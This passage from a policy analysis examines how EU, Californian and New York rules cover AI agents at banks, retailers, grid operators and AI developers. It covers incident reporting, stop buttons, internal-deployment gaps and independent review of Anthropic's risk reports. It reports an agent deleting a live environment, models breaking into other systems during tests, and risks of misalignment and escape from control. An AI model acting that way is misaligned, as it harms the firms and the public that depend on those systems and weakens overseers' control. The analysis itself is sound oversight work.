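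The retailer's and the bank's agents meet all four conditions, and so does the grid operator's if the Commission's draft is right. The developer's agent is a partial exception because duties attach to its model. Moving to another country would seldom close the gap, since Colorado's law applies based on decisions about people and California's based on the computing power used in training.

### The same outage at three firms

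The agent Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. EU reporting rules probably didn't apply, because the outage affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, according to The Decoder. They would apply if the same thing happened to a cloud provider, a bank or a retailer in the EU.

| Who has the outage | Who must receive a report | Must the report mention the agent? |
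|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | National incident response team or cybersecurity authority | No |
| Bank | Financial supervisor | Not expressly, but the report must be complete |
| Retailer selling only its own goods | Usually nobody; the data protection authority if lost personal data puts people at risk | No |
| Retailer whose site also hosts other traders | As for the cloud provider, if enough EU users are affected | No |

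The cloud provider must report an outage of a whole service, but it must report the failure of a single function only if enough users were affected. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, lists a separate reporting threshold for incidents that compromise the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data and affect more than 5% of a cloud service's EU users or more than a million of them. An agent that wiped customers' files would arguably have compromised the integrity of that data.

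The bank's report is the most detailed. The form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) has dozens of fields, but none of their names mentions AI. The accompanying instructions (European Commission, 2025) list five broad root causes: malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events. A bank that blamed the engineer's excessive permissions, as Amazon did, could choose human error or process failure. Another bank might choose system failure, which includes wrong settings, after an identical accident, so a supervisor who sorted the reports by cause could not tell which accidents involved agents.

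The form also has free-text fields for describing the incident and its root causes, and the European Commission requires the information to be "complete and accurate". If the bank knew that its agent had chosen to delete the environment but wrote only that permissions were too broad, the supervisor could fairly call the report incomplete. This requirement is a better legal basis for disclosing the agent's role than anything in NIS2's list of contents, but the supervisor can enforce it only if it learns about the agent some other way.

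The ordinary retailer would probably report nothing, even if the agent deleted customer records, as long as a backup restored them before anyone was harmed. None of the firms would have to report a serious incident under the AI Act, because none of these agents is high-risk.

### Three gaps in the rules for AI developers

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, covers the case in the last row of the first table. It compares the EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. It finds three gaps and traces them all to product law's assumption that a company first develops something and then releases it.

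The first is unclear scope. The federal bill, for example, defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would never affect a model that stayed in-house. The developer would still have to hand over code and model weights on request. Neither New York's law nor California's defines "extensive" internal use.

The second gap arises because a company can change an internal tool every day, whereas customers want a product to stay the same from one week to the next. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may have abilities that nobody has assessed, though each change looked too small to disclose. The EU's Code of Practice and both state laws largely let the company decide which changes matter.

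The third is a lack of information. A regulator normally establishes that a company is covered before demanding documents. With an in-house system, the facts needed to establish coverage, such as the computing power used in training, are often in those documents. Under New York's registration duty, the state learns which large developers exist, but not what they run internally.

Kwon and Casper add that EU regulators would mainly see a developer's general safety framework for an in-house model, because the detailed Model Reports are due when a model goes on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their argument elsewhere in the paper, based on recital 97, that most in-house models already count as on the market. If that argument is right, the AI Office should also receive the detailed report; otherwise, the Code does not apply to the model at all.

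They see good reasons why legislators have not closed these gaps. An agent that writes training code is doing useful work and is also part of an experiment. A broad research exemption would let companies label everything research, but a narrow one would burden real research. Regulators need details that are valuable trade secrets, although the banking, nuclear and drug industries have found ways to show such secrets to inspectors without publishing them. Competition adds to the difficulty, because isolating a powerful model from the internet and vetting everyone who uses it costs money and slows a company down relative to its rivals.

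The paper covers developers that use their own models, and only part of it applies to firms that buy agents. The retailer is clearly in scope as a deployer. But its agent can change overnight, without any regulator knowing, when the seller replaces the model or an engineer adds a permission.

### Is a stop button any use?

Even a high-risk classification might not prevent an outage like Kiro's. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to let people interrupt it, for example with a stop button. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, object that an agent can do things nobody can undo and may have no "safe state" to return to.

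The Kiro case illustrates their objection. An engineer who noticed the deletion after a minute could have stopped the agent, but the environment would still have been gone. Stopping the agent between the deletion and the rebuild might even have prolonged the outage. Google's "Red Button" has the same weakness. Google's dry runs and approval steps matter more because they come before the action.

Gardhouse and Oueslati also criticise the Act for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when controlling a fast agent requires automatic logs and software that detects unusual behaviour. This is a little unfair, because Article 12 already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and a provider that took its risk management duty under Article 9 seriously would require a person's approval before irreversible actions. The Act allows for the right safeguards but doesn't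 name them, and it doesn't require a stop button for the retailer or the bank.

### What outsiders can verify

Most of what outsiders know about developers' in-house agents comes from the developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the fullest accounts, and deals partly with misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. For some forms of misalignment, the company argues that catastrophic harm is more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use. If so, laws whose duties begin mainly at sale would largely miss the more likely source of that harm.

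METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capabilities are not a reassuring reason for the risk to be low, because capabilities are growing quickly.

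Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a company with more to hide could have used the same terms to redact or block the review.

Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. In November the team published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but the public can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to keep it from other AI developers.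 In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it was less sure than the company and thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outside review can still turn up things a company has missed. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The fourth incident went unnoticed for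 seven months, and a duty to report incidents achieves little while the company is unaware of them.

METR can do this work only because companies give it access. That was also true of the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A legal right of access would help, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors would have much to audit yet, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This seems right about a model's hidden aims, but these problems are less of an obstacle to answering simpler questions, such as which systems an agent can change and whether anyone has to approve its changes.

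### The case for leaving the law alone

People who think the current rules are sufficient could point to what legislators chose to cover. The EU wrote a closed list of high-risk uses. In July 2026, months after the Kiro outage became public, it narrowed the definition of a safety component and did not add operations agents to the list. California limited its law to developers of the most powerful models. Legislators may have reasonably decided that hiring software and frontier models deserved attention first.

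Operational law also covers accidents whatever their cause. A payment outage that stops customers paying their rent does the same harm whether an agent, a script or a tired engineer caused it. A rule for agents alone would understate the risk of an old script with the same permissions, and would give firms a reason to argue about whether a tool counts as AI. DORA avoids that argument because it covers every change.

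If Amazon is right that misconfigured access caused the Kiro outage, the remedy is ordinary access control. According to The Decoder, the company also called AI's involvement "a coincidence" and said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Critics have also exaggerated the incident. Gardhouse and Oueslati call it a "regional outage", but Amazon says it affected one cost-tracking service in one region.

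This argument is strong for the bank, because DORA requires the independent approval that Kiro's change reportedly lacked. A separate AI law for the bank's agent would mostly repeat what the bank already has to do.

The case is only partly convincing for the grid operator. NIS2 makes the operator answerable for an outage, but lets it decide how much to test the agent and when a person must approve a change. An authority might not question those decisions until after an accident, which would be too late to protect anyone hurt by, for example, a live cable left on a street.

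By contrast, hardly any operational law applies to the retailer's agent, so the claim that existing rules already cover it is wrong. But a broken web shop mostly hurts the retailer itself, and its customers can buy elsewhere. Leaving this gap in the law is defensible because the harm is limited.

The argument is weakest for the AI developer. Cybersecurity and financial rules protect services that people depend on, and an agent that quietly corrupts a safety test may not interrupt any service. If the next model turned out to be dangerous, some of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The gap was probably not deliberate, at least in the EU, where legislators wrote that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to duties but left the main article unclear.

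Amazon's point about evidence deserves more scepticism than it has received. Amazon may have good internal figures, but outsiders cannot check whether agents make more mistakes than engineers, since official incident forms include no questions about agents. Because nobody has to collect this evidence, we can conclude little from its absence.

### Which repairs would help?

The simplest fix would be to add a question to existing incident forms asking whether an AI agent made or approved the change that led to the incident. A firm could answer from its logs if the agent had its own account, and would not have to decide whether AI was "the cause". California already asks frontier developers whether an incident involved internal use, and the UK is considering something similar for its own regime. To show that agents are more dangerous than people, authorities would also need to know how many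 changes agents make in total, which they could ask a sample of firms. The question would reach cloud providers, banks and grid operators, but seldom retailers.

The Commission has limited power to make operations agents high-risk. Article 7 of the AI Act lets it add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. But a new use must fall within one of the list's eight existing areas, and must threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. Maintaining a grid's control software could qualify, and adding it would settle the dispute over the grid operator's agent. Repairing a web shop fits none of the areas. Work on the bank's payment systems fits poorly, because the area for essential services is about people's access to things like credit and benefits. Even if a use did fit an area, a risk of purely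 financial loss would not be enough to add it.

Gardhouse and Oueslati would leave the Act as it is and cover agents in its technical standards. The standards would explain what human oversight means for an agent that acts on its own, how to manage the data it collects while working, and how to measure accuracy when a task has no single right answer. They also want the AI Office to tell model providers how to assess the risk that customers will build agents on their models. All of this would be useful, especially since the Act's list of attacks does not mention instructions hidden in a web page or a ticket. But the standards would not bind anyone whose agent falls outside the high-risk category. They might still affect the bank if its contract required the supplier to follow them.

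A public register of individual agents looks less promising, because firms can start and discard agents within minutes and the register would be out of date at once. New York's approach of registering developers is more practical. For ordinary firms, an internal inventory that an authority can demand to see would serve the same purpose, provided it lists what each agent can change.

The remaining option is to base duties on an agent's permissions, which match the danger most closely. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or whether it can access sensitive infrastructure. They worry that regulators would have to trust companies' descriptions of their systems. Their alternative is a fixed limit, such as the total computing power a system has used while running, which is easier to check but may have little to do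 with risk.

A rule based on permissions would avoid part of this problem. An engineer's description of an agent may be vague, but the access control system records what the agent's account can delete, and an auditor can read that record. A law could require that any agent able to destroy or reconfigure a production system has its own identity, passes tests that include misleading names and ambiguous instructions, and gets independent approval for actions it cannot reverse. Such a law would cover all four example agents from the day they received that access, whatever their stated purpose.

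Such a rule would need a size threshold, or it would also apply to someone like Alexey Grigorev, who was running a course website. Legislators would have to explain why a script with the same permissions is exempt, and the best answer is that a script does only what its author wrote, while an agent picks its own steps. Permissions also change often, so an annual check would miss many changes. The rule would probably work best as an addition to NIS2, under which authorities already supervise access rights, with a separate duty for AI developers. Kwon and Casper mention a penalty for developers that might matter more than a fine, which is to bar a company from releasing new models until it shows that it is following the rules for the ones it uses itself.
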